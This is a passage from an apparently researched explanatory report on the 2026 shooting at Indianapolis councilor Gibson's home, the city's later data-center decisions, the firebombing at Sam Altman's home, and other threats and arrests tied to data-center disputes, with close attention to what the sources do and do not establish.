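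Some news reports attributed a specific motive to the shooter. Dorgan and Nightingale both repeated the error that Gibson had voted for the data center, and the Indy Daily Brief said the note suggested retaliation for his vote. The note does not show whether the shooter made the same mistake or was angry about Gibson's speech, his Facebook post or his refusal to use the call-down.

The message may also have been insincere. Someone with a private grudge could have used the public controversy over data centers as cover. No published evidence points to this, and a real grievance over data centers remains a much more likely explanation. To test this possibility, detectives would first have to identify a suspect, then examine that person's messages, movements and earlier dealings with Gibson.

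## What Indianapolis did after the shooting

The City-County Council approved the Metrobloks rezoning on 4 May 2026, four weeks after the shooting. Jesse Brown, the Democratic councilor who had spoken against the project in February, tried to pull it from the agenda, which would have delayed the vote and forced a public hearing. WFYI's *Indianapolis council approves data center for Martindale-Brightwood* (2026) reports that his motion failed. Mirror Indy's republished version says this was because only the councilor for the affected district can make that request, known as a call-down. Gibson, who represents Martindale-Brightwood, had already ruled out making one.

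Neither version makes clear whether councilors voted Brown's motion down or the chair refused to accept it. Neither gives a tally for the rezoning or reports how Gibson voted. He probably voted yes, since he supported the project, but he could have abstained or missed the vote. If he did vote for the data center, that vote came four weeks after the shooting, which many reports described as a response to his vote.

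Brown conceded that no answer would please everyone. "Why would we not err on the side of just calling for a vote," he asked, since that would have led to a hearing. The opponents probably would have lost anyway, because they needed fifteen votes against the project and had seven known critics on the council in February. Still, a hearing would have given residents their only chance to make their case to the elected officials who had the final say.

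At the same meeting, the council passed a nonbinding resolution from Brown that urged the commission to temporarily stop approving "high-impact" data centers. Councilors had been closely divided on the subject before the shooting. In January, Mirror Indy (2026) reported that an earlier data center resolution had failed by 13 votes to 11, with Republican Josh Bain abstaining because of a project in his district.

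### Councilors' home addresses

News reports directly attribute one lasting change to the shooting: the council removed its members' home addresses from their public ethics forms.

Councilors had to disclose on annual forms where they lived, where they worked, and any city payments of more than $5,000 to their employer, Anderson reported. The proposal dropped the home address and kept the business address. It also covered the city's website, according to WRTV. The council's ethics committee passed it 4 to 1 in late May, and the full council passed it in early June. Axios' *No more delays for Indy's data center rules* described the council's vote as a response to the attack on Gibson's house but did not give the tally.

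Jessica McCormick, the Democrat who sponsored the change, wanted a clear separation between councilors' private lives and their public roles. She argued that residents would not lose access to councilors, because they could still call or write, and that showing up at a councilor's house was never a good way to make contact. Gibson told WRTV that before the attack he had wanted people to know everything about him, including where he lived. He now thought an address was "probably not needed out of the public domain".

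Frank Mascari, also a Democrat, cast the only vote against the proposal in committee. "I'm not going to hide in this low-level political position that I'm in," he said. He added that people come to his business two or three times a week for help and that he wants to be available to them. This example supports McCormick's case as much as his own, because business addresses stay public. A stronger argument for disclosure is that district councilors must live in the districts they represent, and a published address lets any voter check that they do.

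Bain did not see the change as hiding. He blamed the political climate and said he had received death threats, pipe bomb threats and threats of swatting (making a false emergency report to send armed police to someone's home). Anderson's article does not connect those threats to data centers.

Even supporters expected little protection from the new rule. Michael-Paul Hart, the Republican who had called down Google's project in 2025, pointed out that councilors' addresses still appear on other forms. Gibson said anyone could find most addresses through Google. He had also lived in the same house for decades, so plenty of people already knew where it was. Police have not said publicly how the shooter found the house, and there is no way to tell whether the rule would have made a difference. The rule does remove an easy official source for someone who doesn't already know a councilor's address.

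The change did not affect financial disclosure requirements. In July, Mirror Indy (2026) reported that the forms still covered councilors' employers, their spouses' employers, gifts over $100, board memberships and financial interests in companies that do business with the city. By then, the ethics committee was discussing whether to require more, including individual stocks. That discussion was unrelated to the shooting and followed an investigation by Mirror Indy and the Indianapolis Star into Mayor Joe Hogsett's administration.

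The coverage mentions extra security only at the council's meeting on the evening of 6 April. Later reports describe no permanent change.

### From zoning rules to a moratorium

The city also changed its policy on data centers in the months after the shooting, but news reports attribute the change to protests and lobbying. Six councilors had already asked for clear rules in February, and the city unveiled a draft ordinance in April.

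The draft would create a special zoning district for data centers. Axios reported that each new project would need a full rezoning and a public hearing, which would bring it before the council. The rezoning requirement was potentially the most important change in the draft, because Sabey had avoided a council vote in Decatur Township by asking for a variance of use. The commission was due to consider the draft on 20 May and again on 3 June, but each time planning staff asked for longer to review comments and make amendments.

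The commission finally voted on 1 July in front of a packed room. Many speakers asked for a moratorium on data centers, but the commissioners backed the proposed zoning district for them by 5 votes to 3, according to WIBC's *Indy Rejects Data Center Moratorium, Moves Zoning Plan Forward* (2026). People in the crowd shouted expletives at the commissioners as they left. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indy advances data center zoning district, ignores calls for moratorium* (2026) reported that planners had modeled the district, Special Use 47, on the rules for medium industrial developments.

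The proposal would limit a data center's noise to 55 decibels, the level Metrobloks's noise consultants had used for residential property lines. A developer would have to submit plans for noise, water and electricity, hide mechanical equipment from view, and explain how it would decommission the site if the data center closed. The main building would have to stand at least 400 feet from the property line.

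The 400-foot rule is stricter than critics suggested when they told the city that these rules put no meaningful limit on where data centers could go. On a square lot of 14 acres, about the size of the Metrobloks site, even the center is only about 390 feet from the nearest edge. If the distance applies to every boundary, no main building could comply on a site of that shape and size, and developers would have to look for much larger sites. Critics also complained, correctly, that the rules would apply only to new projects and so would not help Martindale-Brightwood.

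Nine days after the commission's vote, council president Maggie Lewis announced she would amend the zoning proposal to establish a data center moratorium. *Indy council to pursue data center moratorium in response to community push* (Inside INdiana Business, 2026) presented the decision as a response to public pressure, and *Indianapolis council president to ask for data center moratorium* (Anderson, 2026) placed it after months of protests at city meetings and calls from residents for a pause. A council committee took up the measure on 13 July, while opponents of data centers rallied outside, and sent it to the full council. *Data center moratorium advances for Indianapolis* (Anderson, 2026) also cited months of community pressure.

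The council passed the moratorium by 23 votes to 1 on 10 August, with Hart casting the only vote against it. The council has 25 seats, so Gibson either voted for the moratorium or was the one member who did not vote. Lewis said the pause would give the city time to assess the effects on utilities and water services and to discuss safeguards with residents (McDaniel, 2026, *Data Center Moratorium Moves Forward After Indy Council Vote*).

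Hart wanted the city to set development standards instead. He predicted that developers would use the pause to draw up plans for when it ended. He may well be right, and a moratorium doesn't by itself settle what the rules should be. But without a pause, developers could have kept winning approvals under the old rules while councilors argued over the new ones. The commission approved one more large project in July, while the moratorium was still going through the council.

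The moratorium still needed the commission's agreement. Mirror Indy (2026) noted that Hogsett, who supported the moratorium, appoints five of the commission's nine members. The commission approved it on 19 August, seven weeks after passing over the same idea. Marion County cannot approve new data centers through the end of 2027 (Cassel, 2026, *New data centers temporarily banned in Marion County*). In October the county set up a committee to study data centers, involve the public and consider regulations (Cassel, 2026, *Indianapolis group will examine data centers, propose regulations*). The pause will end after the November 2027 council elections, just as the councilors' current terms end. If the current council has not adopted rules by then, the next one will have to deal with whatever plans developers have prepared.

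Statewide opposition to data centers explains the Indianapolis moratorium vote better than the shooting does. The commission was still refusing a pause nearly three months after the attack, so the timing gives little reason to think the shooting caused the moratorium. Axios counted a dozen Indiana counties with pauses by June, and two more, Marshall and Cass, had banned data centers outright in April. The shooting may have had some indirect influence, since it made the dispute national news and frightened councilors.

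### Sabey and DC Blox

The moratorium does not affect three data centers that the commission had already approved: Metrobloks, Sabey and DC Blox. The commission approved the DC Blox campus, near Irvington on the east side, by 6 votes to 1 on 15 July, two days after the council committee advanced the moratorium. DC Blox, a Georgia developer, planned two buildings with 31 diesel generators on the site of a former Ford plant, across a trail from an elementary school. Mirror Indy (2026) reported that DC Blox expected to create about 600 temporary construction jobs and 21 permanent ones.

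DC Blox requested a variance of use rather than a rezoning, so the council had no vote on it. Heather Rodriguez, who chairs the board that oversees the neighboring school, called the request "a rezoning dressed up as a variance" and argued that it should go before the council. Residents of Decatur Township had made the same objection to Sabey.

The council had a say when DC Blox asked for a tax break, because the site is in a tax increment financing district, where incentives need the council's approval. The package was worth an estimated $113 million, of which $92.5 million would have gone to future tenants. In return, the company would have put about $28.5 million toward a community inclusion plan. A council committee recommended against the deal in November (Weddle, 2026, *Committee recommends no tax break for controversial Indianapolis data center*).

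DC Blox withdrew its request on 2 December, five days before the full council was due to vote. Hart, who supported the project in his district, said, "I recognize there's no path forward on votes" (Fenwick, 2026, *DC Blox pulls request for $113M in tax breaks*). The company cited community concerns and a changing political landscape, according to Focal News, a small local news site (*DC BLOX Withdraws Tax Abatement Request for East-Side Data Center*, 2026). DC Blox still has permission to build, but Fenwick described the project's future as unclear.

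Sabey did better with a much larger request. In September the commission gave it more than $240 million in tax breaks for its $4.3 billion campus (Cassel, 2026, *City approves $240 million tax break*). No elected official voted on that package. The two outcomes suggest that the choice of deciding body matters a great deal to a developer. Metrobloks, like Sabey, needs approval only from the commission.

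### Where the Metrobloks project stands

In early December 2026, Metrobloks had its rezoning but no tax abatement, and there were no reports that construction had started. Mirror Indy wrote in August that the company "is building" the data center, but two months later *Residents leave data center meeting with more questions than answers* (Benson, 2026) still described it as planned. Metrobloks promised in its sales listing that the first power would be available by March 2027, which now looks unlikely.

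The abatement has been under negotiation since at least the spring. In late May, Gibson told WRTV that the data center was a "done deal" and that he was taking part in the talks (*Black Church Coalition demands halt to incentives for data centers*). Indianapolis Economic Development Inc., the city's business development nonprofit, published its proposal in July. Metrobloks would save nearly $56 million, Mirror Indy (2026) reported: about $13.5 million in property tax on the site over 10 years and $42 million in tax on servers and other equipment over 15 years. A future tenant could save up to another $339 million on its own equipment.

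City documents stated that the project "would not be economically feasible without the tax abatement incentive". Outsiders can't easily check this claim, and any company that wants an abatement has a reason to make it. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Gibson's description of the project as a done deal, since the company had no abatement in May.

Megan Vukusich, director of the Department of Metropolitan Development, opposed the proposed incentives because the council was working on a moratorium. She told Mirror Indy (2026) that offering them "at this time is not appropriate". Her department's planner had recommended the rezoning. The commission was due to vote on 5 August, but a city official asked for two more weeks to finish an outline of the company's commitments (Mirror Indy, 2026). The vote was then postponed several more times.

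By October, Metrobloks was offering $22.5 million in community investment if it got the tax breaks, up from the $2.5 million it had pledged in April. Residents at a public meeting on 7 October were skeptical, and many still did not want the data center at all. Cierra Johnson, now president of One Voice, lives near the site and said she had considered moving away. "I cannot sacrifice the health and safety of my family for any reason," she said.

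Published figures for the tax package differ. Benson gave it as $56 million in her report on that meeting. Focal News' *Martindale Brightwood Residents Face Unelected Board in Data Center Tax Fight* (2026), published on 3 December, put the company's savings at more than $183 million and also dated the package to October. The higher figure might include some savings for tenants, as the DC Blox total did, but it does not match the July estimate for tenants either. The neighborhood would get about 40 cents for each dollar of tax savings if the total is $56 million, and about 12 cents if it is $183 million. Focal News also mentioned that the neighborhood might later get another $10 million.

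Indianapolis Economic Development expects the commission to hear the request on 16 December. Two of the commission's nine seats are vacant, and Focal News reported that Metrobloks needs four votes from the remaining seven members. Residents of Irvington joined a small protest in support of Martindale-Brightwood on 3 December, the day after DC Blox gave up. One of them, Megan Lapa, said, "They deserve the same outcome that Irvington fought for."

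If the commission refuses the abatement, Metrobloks could still build, but at a much higher cost. The project has also been challenged in court. A group of Martindale-Brightwood residents and the Hoosier Environmental Council, an Indiana advocacy group, asked for a judicial review of the rezoning in the spring, and Focal News described a case over the land use as still open in December. A ruling against the rezoning would hurt the company more than losing the tax break, because its permission to build would be in doubt.

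### Campaigns against incumbents

The Black Church Coalition, a group of local clergy who had organized against Metrobloks, warned in April that Gibson and other councilors could face opposition at the next election if they appeared to go against their constituents on data centers. The Indianapolis Business Journal mentioned this warning in its article on the campaigns against incumbent councilors. The article was modified on 4 December 2026 but gives no original publication date, so the campaigns may have started earlier.

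The Journal dates the warning, which was about votes, only to April, so it may have come before or after the shooting. But the idea of unseating councilors over data centers was older. In January, a resident who left a councilors' forum early wrote on Facebook that she hoped "a lot of people" would run for the council.

Gibson could be vulnerable, since he won the 2023 Democratic primary by only 365 votes, according to Ballotpedia's totals. If no Republican runs this time either, the May 2027 primary will again decide the seat, and a few hundred people who changed their minds over Metrobloks could defeat him. But he has the advantages of an incumbent, and many voters in the district may care more about other issues. The attack may also have won him some sympathy.

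The coalition put the same pressure on Mayor Hogsett. About two dozen members gathered outside a church in late May to demand an end to incentives for Metrobloks, and said Hogsett's office had ignored at least three requests for a meeting. Pastor Regan Robinson warned that if the mayor shut the clergy out of his office, he would lose access to their congregations at election time. Hogsett was considering another term at the time but has since decided not to run in 2027. Focal News' *Hogsett's Exit Sparks Democratic Primary Battle Over Indianapolis's Direction* (2026) described a party divided between Vop Osili and Andrea Hunley. Both had sided with the neighborhood before the shooting, Osili in the councilors' joint statement and Hunley at a rally.

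## The April 2026 incidents at Sam Altman's home

Four days after the shooting at Gibson's home, a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Two days later, police arrested two people over a gunshot near the same property. The firebombing led to state and federal prosecutions. The gunshot may well have been unrelated to Altman, although many outlets treated it as a second attack on him.

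### The firebombing of 10 April

The most detailed account comes from an FBI agent's sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026). It refers to Altman and OpenAI only as "Victim-1" and "Company-1", but the Associated Press identified both in *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The agent wrote the statement to justify an arrest, so it gives the government's side and only part of the evidence.

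The accused man, Daniel Moreno-Gama, was 20 and lived in Spring, Texas, a suburb of Houston. According to Villalobos, he traveled to California and, at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Altman owned. It started a fire on top of a driveway gate, and he fled. Nobody was hurt.

At about 5:00 a.m. he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff told investigators that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. San Francisco police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document. Cameras recorded him at both places.

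Many reports put the two incidents less than an hour apart. The Associated Press, for instance, reported that the firebombing happened at about 4 a.m. The times in the complaint are 83 minutes apart and are probably more accurate, because investigators had video from both sites.

State prosecutors describe more preparation. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026), Moreno-Gama brought a knife, a gun, ammunition and a list of targets from Texas, then obtained several containers of kerosene. The FBI's list of what he had with him at OpenAI does not include a gun. But *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that a housekeeper found one two days later in a hotel room registered to him.

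### The document about AI

The document had three parts, and Moreno-Gama had put his name on the first. In it he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, encouraged others to commit crimes against people who run or fund AI companies, and listed names and addresses. The second part discussed what he called "our impending extinction" and the danger that AI poses to humanity. The third was a letter to Altman, in case he survived, calling on him to redeem himself. Villalobos believes that Moreno-Gama emailed a similar version to people at his former college on the day of the attack.

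This is much better evidence of a motive than the unsigned three-word note in Indianapolis. It also points to a different grievance, since the passages that Villalobos quotes or summarizes are about human extinction and AI executives and do not mention data centers, electricity bills or water.

Moreno-Gama had been writing about the same fear on Substack since January, according to The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman’s home, days after Molotov attack* (2026). Several reports noted that the New Yorker had published a critical investigation of Altman just before the attack. The article could have influenced the timing, but Moreno-Gama's opposition to AI predated it by months.

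He had also belonged to an online forum run by PauseAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to temporarily halt development of the most advanced AI. PauseAI told the Associated Press that he had no role in the organization. He had joined the forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group said one had been flagged as "ambiguous". The Next Web reported that a moderator had once warned him that advocating violence could get him removed.

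Altman responded within hours with a blog post that included a photograph of his husband and their child. He hoped the photograph might discourage the next attacker. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

### The charges

Federal prosecutors filed two charges on 13 April. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) gives the penalties:

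- **Attempted damage and destruction of property by means of explosives:** at least five years in prison and at most 20.
- **Possession of an unregistered firearm:** at most 10 years. Federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm, so this charge does not depend on the gun from the hotel.

The explosives charge applies only to property used in interstate commerce or in an activity that affects it. Villalobos says that OpenAI operates in interstate commerce but does not explain how the houses meet the test. In *Jones v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the law does not cover an owner-occupied home with no commercial use. Prosecutors may therefore have to base this charge on what happened at the headquarters, even though the only fire was at the house.

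The state case is broader and carries a heavier possible sentence. San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins filed eight counts over the attack on the house. Two are for attempted murder, and the others cover arson of the gate, attempted arson, and possessing and using the firebomb. Three more counts concern the headquarters: attempted criminal threats, attempted arson of an occupied building, and possession of flammable material. Jenkins said the state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, the Associated Press reported. She alleged that Moreno-Gama tried to kill Altman and a security guard at the house.

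Neither set of charges includes terrorism. The federal prosecutor in San Francisco, Craig Missakian, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. The Associated Press quoted him without the condition, which made it sound as if his office had already decided to do so.

### The defense's account

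Moreno-Gama first appeared in state court on 14 April. The judge held him without bail and gave his lawyers three more weeks before he had to enter a plea, according to Fox News' *Suspect in Sam Altman Molotov cocktail plot cries meltdown, not attempted murder*. On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, Newsday (2026) reported.

His public defender in the state case, Diamond Ward, argues that prosecutors have charged him with far too much. She called it "a property crime at best" and stressed that nobody was injured, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She also said he had a history of autism and mental illness and was in an "acute mental health crisis". Jenkins replied that there was no evidence of mental health problems. She said she saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission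 to be", according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*.

Jenkins's first claim looked weaker after a hearing on 8 July, when the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that qualified him for mental health diversion, in which a judge pauses a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. Ward said Moreno-Gama had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. Maxwell had reported in June that Moreno-Gama's lawyers were seeking diversion, but after the July hearing the defense said it was not pursuing it for now, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

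A diagnosis does not settle what Moreno-Gama intended, because someone can be psychotic and still plan a trip, buy kerosene and mean to kill. Attempted murder in California, as in Indiana, requires a specific intent to kill, and the document is strong evidence of that intent toward Altman if Moreno-Gama wrote it. The defense can point out that the firebomb burned only a gate. The count involving the guard looks harder to prove, since the published parts of the document single out Altman and other AI leaders. Prosecutors allege that he also meant to kill anyone else in the house.

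### Where the two cases stand

No trial, plea agreement or verdict had been reported in either case by early December 2026. The last detailed news of the state case is from July, when the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence was strong enough for a trial. Moreno-Gama had asked for the extra time. It is unclear from the coverage whether the hearing took place or how it ended.

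Even less is public about the federal case. At the defendant's first appearance, his federal defender, Jodi Linker, did not ask for his release because he was already in custody, but she reserved the right to ask later. The magistrate judge set a preliminary hearing for 12 May, Courthouse News reported. The federal charges were still pending in July.

Police also looked into whether he had help. Maxwell, citing records obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle, reported in June that police were trying to identify a young woman who had called his San Francisco hotel on 8 April to request a late checkout for him. He spent that night in Redding, in the far north of California, and returned to the hotel the next day. Authorities have not explained the trip. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, because someone who knew nothing about an attack could easily have made it as a favor.

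### The gunfire of 12 April

Early on Sunday 12 April, San Francisco police went to Altman's neighborhood after a report of "possible shots fired". According to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026), officers learned that a car carrying two people had driven past a residence around that time. They traced the car's owner, searched a home elsewhere in the city and seized three guns. Police booked two people, aged 25 and 23, for negligent discharge of a firearm. The police statement does not mention Altman or any damage to a building.

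The details that suggest an attack come from the San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet that cited a police report. According to its account, which Fox News (2026) repeated, a Honda sedan stopped near Altman's property at 1:40 a.m., someone fired from the passenger window, and the car sped away. Security staff reported hearing a gunshot, and a camera captured the license plate. Police said they responded at 2:56 a.m., more than an hour later.

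Other outlets described the shooting differently. Engadget's *Two suspects have been arrested for allegedly shooting at Sam Altman's house* said the passenger appeared to fire "at" one side of the property. The Next Web, also relying on the Standard, wrote "on" that side, which leaves open where the gun was pointing. ABC News' headline, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (2026), made the strongest claim and attributed it to police, though the department's written statement does not describe a bullet hitting anything. Readers who saw only that headline would reasonably have concluded that someone had attacked Altman's home twice in three days.

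An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News the next morning that the incident was unrelated to Altman and that nothing indicated anyone had targeted his home. This isn't conclusive, since the company might have wanted to discourage further attention to the house. But OpenAI had confirmed the firebombing two days earlier, so it had little apparent reason to hide a second attack.

The offense police chose also suggests they did not think they could show an attack. Negligent discharge means deliberately firing a gun in a grossly careless way that could injure or kill someone, and it does not require a target. Shooting at an inhabited house is a separate, more serious crime in California, and police did not mention it in their statement. They could have recommended a different charge later if they had found evidence for it, and The Next Web pointed out on 13 April that they had not publicly ruled out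 that the shot was aimed at the property.

Fox News and Engadget both wrote that the two people had been "charged", but police had only booked them, which means recording an arrest at the jail. In San Francisco, the district attorney decides whether to file charges, and there are no reports that her office filed or declined them. The public evidence does not establish a motive for the gunshot near Altman's house or link it to the firebombing.

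### Whether the events are linked to Indianapolis

No investigator has publicly connected either San Francisco incident to the shooting at Gibson's home. The federal complaint describes Moreno-Gama's travel from Texas to California and does not mention Indiana. Neither the Justice Department nor the district attorney mentioned Indianapolis when announcing charges. The reported search for a possible helper concerned the San Francisco hotel.

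The FBI worked on both the Gibson and Altman cases, so it was well placed to notice a connection. Its silence about one is only modest evidence that none exists, since investigators often withhold details and there is no known suspect in Indianapolis to compare with Moreno-Gama. IMPD called the Gibson shooting "isolated" four days before the firebombing, so that description isn't evidence against a connection either.

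Public information gives little reason to suspect a link. The attackers used different weapons in cities about 2,000 miles apart, and the messages expressed different complaints. Moreno-Gama could have heard about the Indianapolis shooting, which was national news by 7 April, but the published parts of his document don't refer to it.

Journalists reported the events together largely because of their timing. The firebombing happened only four days after the Gibson shooting. Both were night-time attacks on homes, one belonging to a supporter of a disputed technology project and the other to the head of a technology company, and AI was an easy way to connect them. Reports of gunfire on 12 April then seemed to add a third attack within a week.

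The Next Web put the two San Francisco incidents under the heading "A broader pattern" and linked them to public anxiety about AI, but acknowledged that any connection between the two was still unresolved. Adding the Indianapolis shooting to the list also groups incidents that are not known to be connected, and counting the 12 April gunshot as an attack overstates the evidence for a trend.

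## Other threats and arrests in data center disputes

*How Worried Should Data Center Developers Be About Violence?*, from the energy news site Heatmap, counted the Gibson shooting as the third sign in 2026 that the fight over data centers could turn violent, after an arrest in Troy, Illinois, and a lawsuit in California. *Data Center Opposition Gets Ugly* (2026), from the trade newsletter Inside Towers, also listed the Troy arrest, along with a false report about a councilwoman's children in northern Indiana. Nobody was hurt in any of the three, and the northern Indiana case probably had little to do with data centers.

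More threats followed between May and August, and one led to a criminal sentence. Police also arrested peaceful opponents at public meetings. Gliha and Freeman (2026) covered the threats and arrests in a September investigation for Scripps News, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*.

### The false report about Amy Drake's children

On the night of 9 December 2025, the St. Joseph County Council held a long public hearing on a data center near New Carlisle, Indiana. 95.3 MNC's *St. Joseph County Councilwoman Amy Drake says her family was target* (2025) put the project's cost at $12 billion. While Councilwoman Amy Drake, a Republican, was at the hearing, someone called the state's child services hotline and claimed that she had left two of her children, aged 8 and 10, home alone.

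Police and a child services worker went to the house in the early hours and found the children safe with their father. Drake called it swatting. The caller had asked for a welfare check rather than reporting an armed emergency, but the call still brought armed officers to her door. Drake left the meeting, then returned and voted with the majority to reject the rezoning.

Three months later, police arrested Gloria Niedbalski, a member of the county's property tax appeals board. Prosecutors charged her with felony identity deception and misdemeanor false informing (Parrott, 2026, *Republican appraiser jailed in Amy Drake child neglect swatting case*). They allege that she posed as an elderly neighbor of Drake's. ABC57's *'Political vengeance,' Drake, GOP leaders respond to swatting arrest* reported that the real neighbor had moved into a nursing home several years earlier and that investigators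 traced the call to Niedbalski's family business. Niedbalski denies making the call.

A magistrate set a higher-than-usual cash bond of $2,000 and ordered Niedbalski to stay away from Drake, as Parrott (2026) reported in *Niedbalski bonds from jail, ordered no contact with Drake*. Niedbalski also resigned from the board. The case was still pending in mid-March, according to 95.3 MNC's *County employee resigns following swatting incident charges* (2026), and there are no later reports of a plea or trial.

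If prosecutors have the right person, the most likely motive is anger over a vote on a local appointment. Early in the same meeting, Drake had voted against giving Niedbalski another term on the tax board. Niedbalski kept the seat with five votes. After the arrest, Drake blamed her vote and accused the suspect of "political vengeance".

The call also came before the council voted on the data center, so it can't have been revenge for Drake's vote against it. No published evidence suggests that the caller wanted to draw her away from the meeting, though that is possible. In April, a month after the arrest made the other explanation public, Inside Towers still presented Drake as an official targeted over her stance on data centers.

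### The arrest in Troy

Cloverleaf Infrastructure wanted to build four data center buildings in Troy, a small Illinois city near St. Louis. Data Center Map's *Cloverleaf Infrastructure Troy Campus* gives the planned capacity as 500 megawatts, nearly seven times the highest figure published for Metrobloks. (The listing places the site in Missouri but gives Troy's Illinois ZIP code.)

Police arrested a local man early in 2026 over an alleged threat to shoot people involved with the project. Inside Towers, citing the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, reported that the arrest was in January and that the alleged targets were city officials or contractors who were considering the proposal. Heatmap reported that the arrest was in February and that the targets were the developer's employees. The accounts almost certainly concern the same man, but the difference in targets matters because a threat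 against officials is an attempt to influence government, which a threat against a company's staff may not be.

Neither account of the Troy case quotes the threat, explains how the man made it, or mentions a charge, his response or an outcome. Both treat the threat as a fact, but it remains an allegation, because an arrest only shows that police thought they had enough evidence to make one.

### The lawsuit in Imperial County

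Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, the California company in Heatmap's list, wants to build a $10 billion data center in Imperial County, in the desert near the Mexican border. Sebastian Rucci, a developer and lawyer, runs the company. inewsource (2026) gave the project's power load as 330 megawatts. Rucci has said it needs about 750,000 gallons of water a day for cooling, according to KPBS's *Imperial Valley data center developer files lawsuit seeking access to Colorado River water* (2026). Metrobloks expects to fill its cooling loops once, with less than a tenth of that daily amount.

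Rucci and his company sued Comite Civico del Valle, a local environmental justice nonprofit, and its director for defamation in March. They accuse the group of hiring a man named Jake Tison to publish more than 100 false posts and videos about them. *Online attacks and Luigi Mangione-inspired death threats in ugly brawl* (Vartabedian, 2026) describes the complaint, which quotes commenters who called for "public executions" and for burning the data center down. One asked why nobody could "get him like Luigi did", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in 2024.

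Heatmap wrote that the activists themselves had allegedly suggested assassinations. The complaint, as Vartabedian describes it, makes the weaker accusation that Tison's posts stirred up his followers, who then made the violent comments. The suit is for defamation, so a win for Rucci would mean that the defendants had published damaging falsehoods about him, not that they had threatened anyone.

Some of the complaint's other examples are plainly political. It accuses opponents of "environmental terrorism" because they warned county supervisors of "slaughter at the voting booth", a promise to vote them out, and put the supervisors' photographs on milk cartons. Rucci's own language has been at least as harsh. He told Vartabedian that his opponents were terrorists who would "scatter like cockroaches" once exposed.

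The nonprofit's lawyer, Douglas Carstens, called the suit meritless and said its main claims lacked a factual basis. He defended the group's work as good-faith advocacy on health and the environment. No court ruling on the claims has been reported.

A separate arrest is better evidence that someone in the county made threats. On 17 April, sheriff's deputies detained a 22-year-old man from El Centro, the county seat, over posts in a Facebook group. County officials accused him of making explicit threats against a local data center developer, according to KPBS's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats* (2026). The officials did not name the developer or quote the posts. Rucci is an obvious possibility because his project dominated the local dispute. The man was in jail on $20,000 bail, and the district attorney said three days after the arrest that his office was preparing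 charges. The coverage does not include the man's response or the outcome of the case.

Residents also fought the project through official channels, with some success. The city of Imperial sued the county for exempting the data center from state environmental review. By June the county had turned against the project it had approved, and local leaders were pursuing lawsuits, new laws and a ballot measure, as CalMatters reported in *Imperial County approved a massive data center. Then it changed its mind*.

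### Threat cases from May onward

The dispute in Dixon, Illinois, is about what counts as a threat. Tom Demmer, a former state representative who runs the economic development association for surrounding Lee County, called police on 27 May about messages from Harley Delander, a 28-year-old resident. One email told Demmer to resign "if you know what's good for you and your family", according to court records quoted in Shaw Local's *Dixon man’s email to LCIDA’s Demmer* (2026). Delander had also called for a protest at Demmer's home. No company had formally proposed a data center in Dixon.

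Prosecutors charged Delander with intimidation, stalking and cyberstalking, all felonies. The police chief attributed the messages to Delander's "disdain for data centers", Shaw Local reported in *Dixon man’s alleged threat to former state representative centered on data center* (2026). Delander was livestreaming when officers came to arrest him. He denied making a threat or stalking Demmer, according to the entertainment site The Nerd Stash. A large group of supporters met him at court on 10 June. No verdict or dismissal has appeared in the coverage.

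The mention of Demmer's family makes the email sound menacing, and a call to gather at his house would have made it more so. But the quoted words do not mention any act of violence, and Delander's lawyers can argue that he was warning of protests or political trouble. Whether the email was a crime is much less clear than it would be if he had threatened to kill someone.

Prosecutors in Utah accused a 56-year-old Salt Lake City man of texting explicit death threats to someone involved in a data center planned for Box Elder County, in the north of the state. KSL reported in *Threats over controversial northern Utah data center result in criminal charges* that he sent the messages between 22 and 28 May. Prosecutors charged him with one count of stalking, four of threatening violence and four of electronic harassment, all misdemeanors. The recipient spent $14,000 on security. The accused man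 later apologized.

In November, a court sentenced a man to two years of probation in what is almost certainly the same Utah case. KSL's *Man gets probation for threatening family of man involved in Stratos* identified the recipient as a spokesman for the investor and television personality Kevin O'Leary on the Stratos project. None of the other threat cases described here has a reported conviction.

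A developer in Nottingham, New Hampshire, withdrew his plan for a data center hours before a town meeting in late May and said he had received death threats, according to Business News Orange County's *New Hampshire data center developer withdraws plans* (2026). His statement is the only public evidence of the threats, and the coverage mentions no arrest. Residents had objected to noise and possible water pollution, and the town had moved the meeting to a larger venue to fit them. He may well have received threats, but the size of the opposition gave him another good reason to withdraw.

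### The time limit in Claremore

Police have also arrested people who threatened nobody. Tom's Hardware's *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting* (2026) reported a count by the technology site Futurism and described most of the 37 as peaceful people who had broken petty rules. Two of them, a farmer in Oklahoma and a teacher in Kansas, became nationally known.

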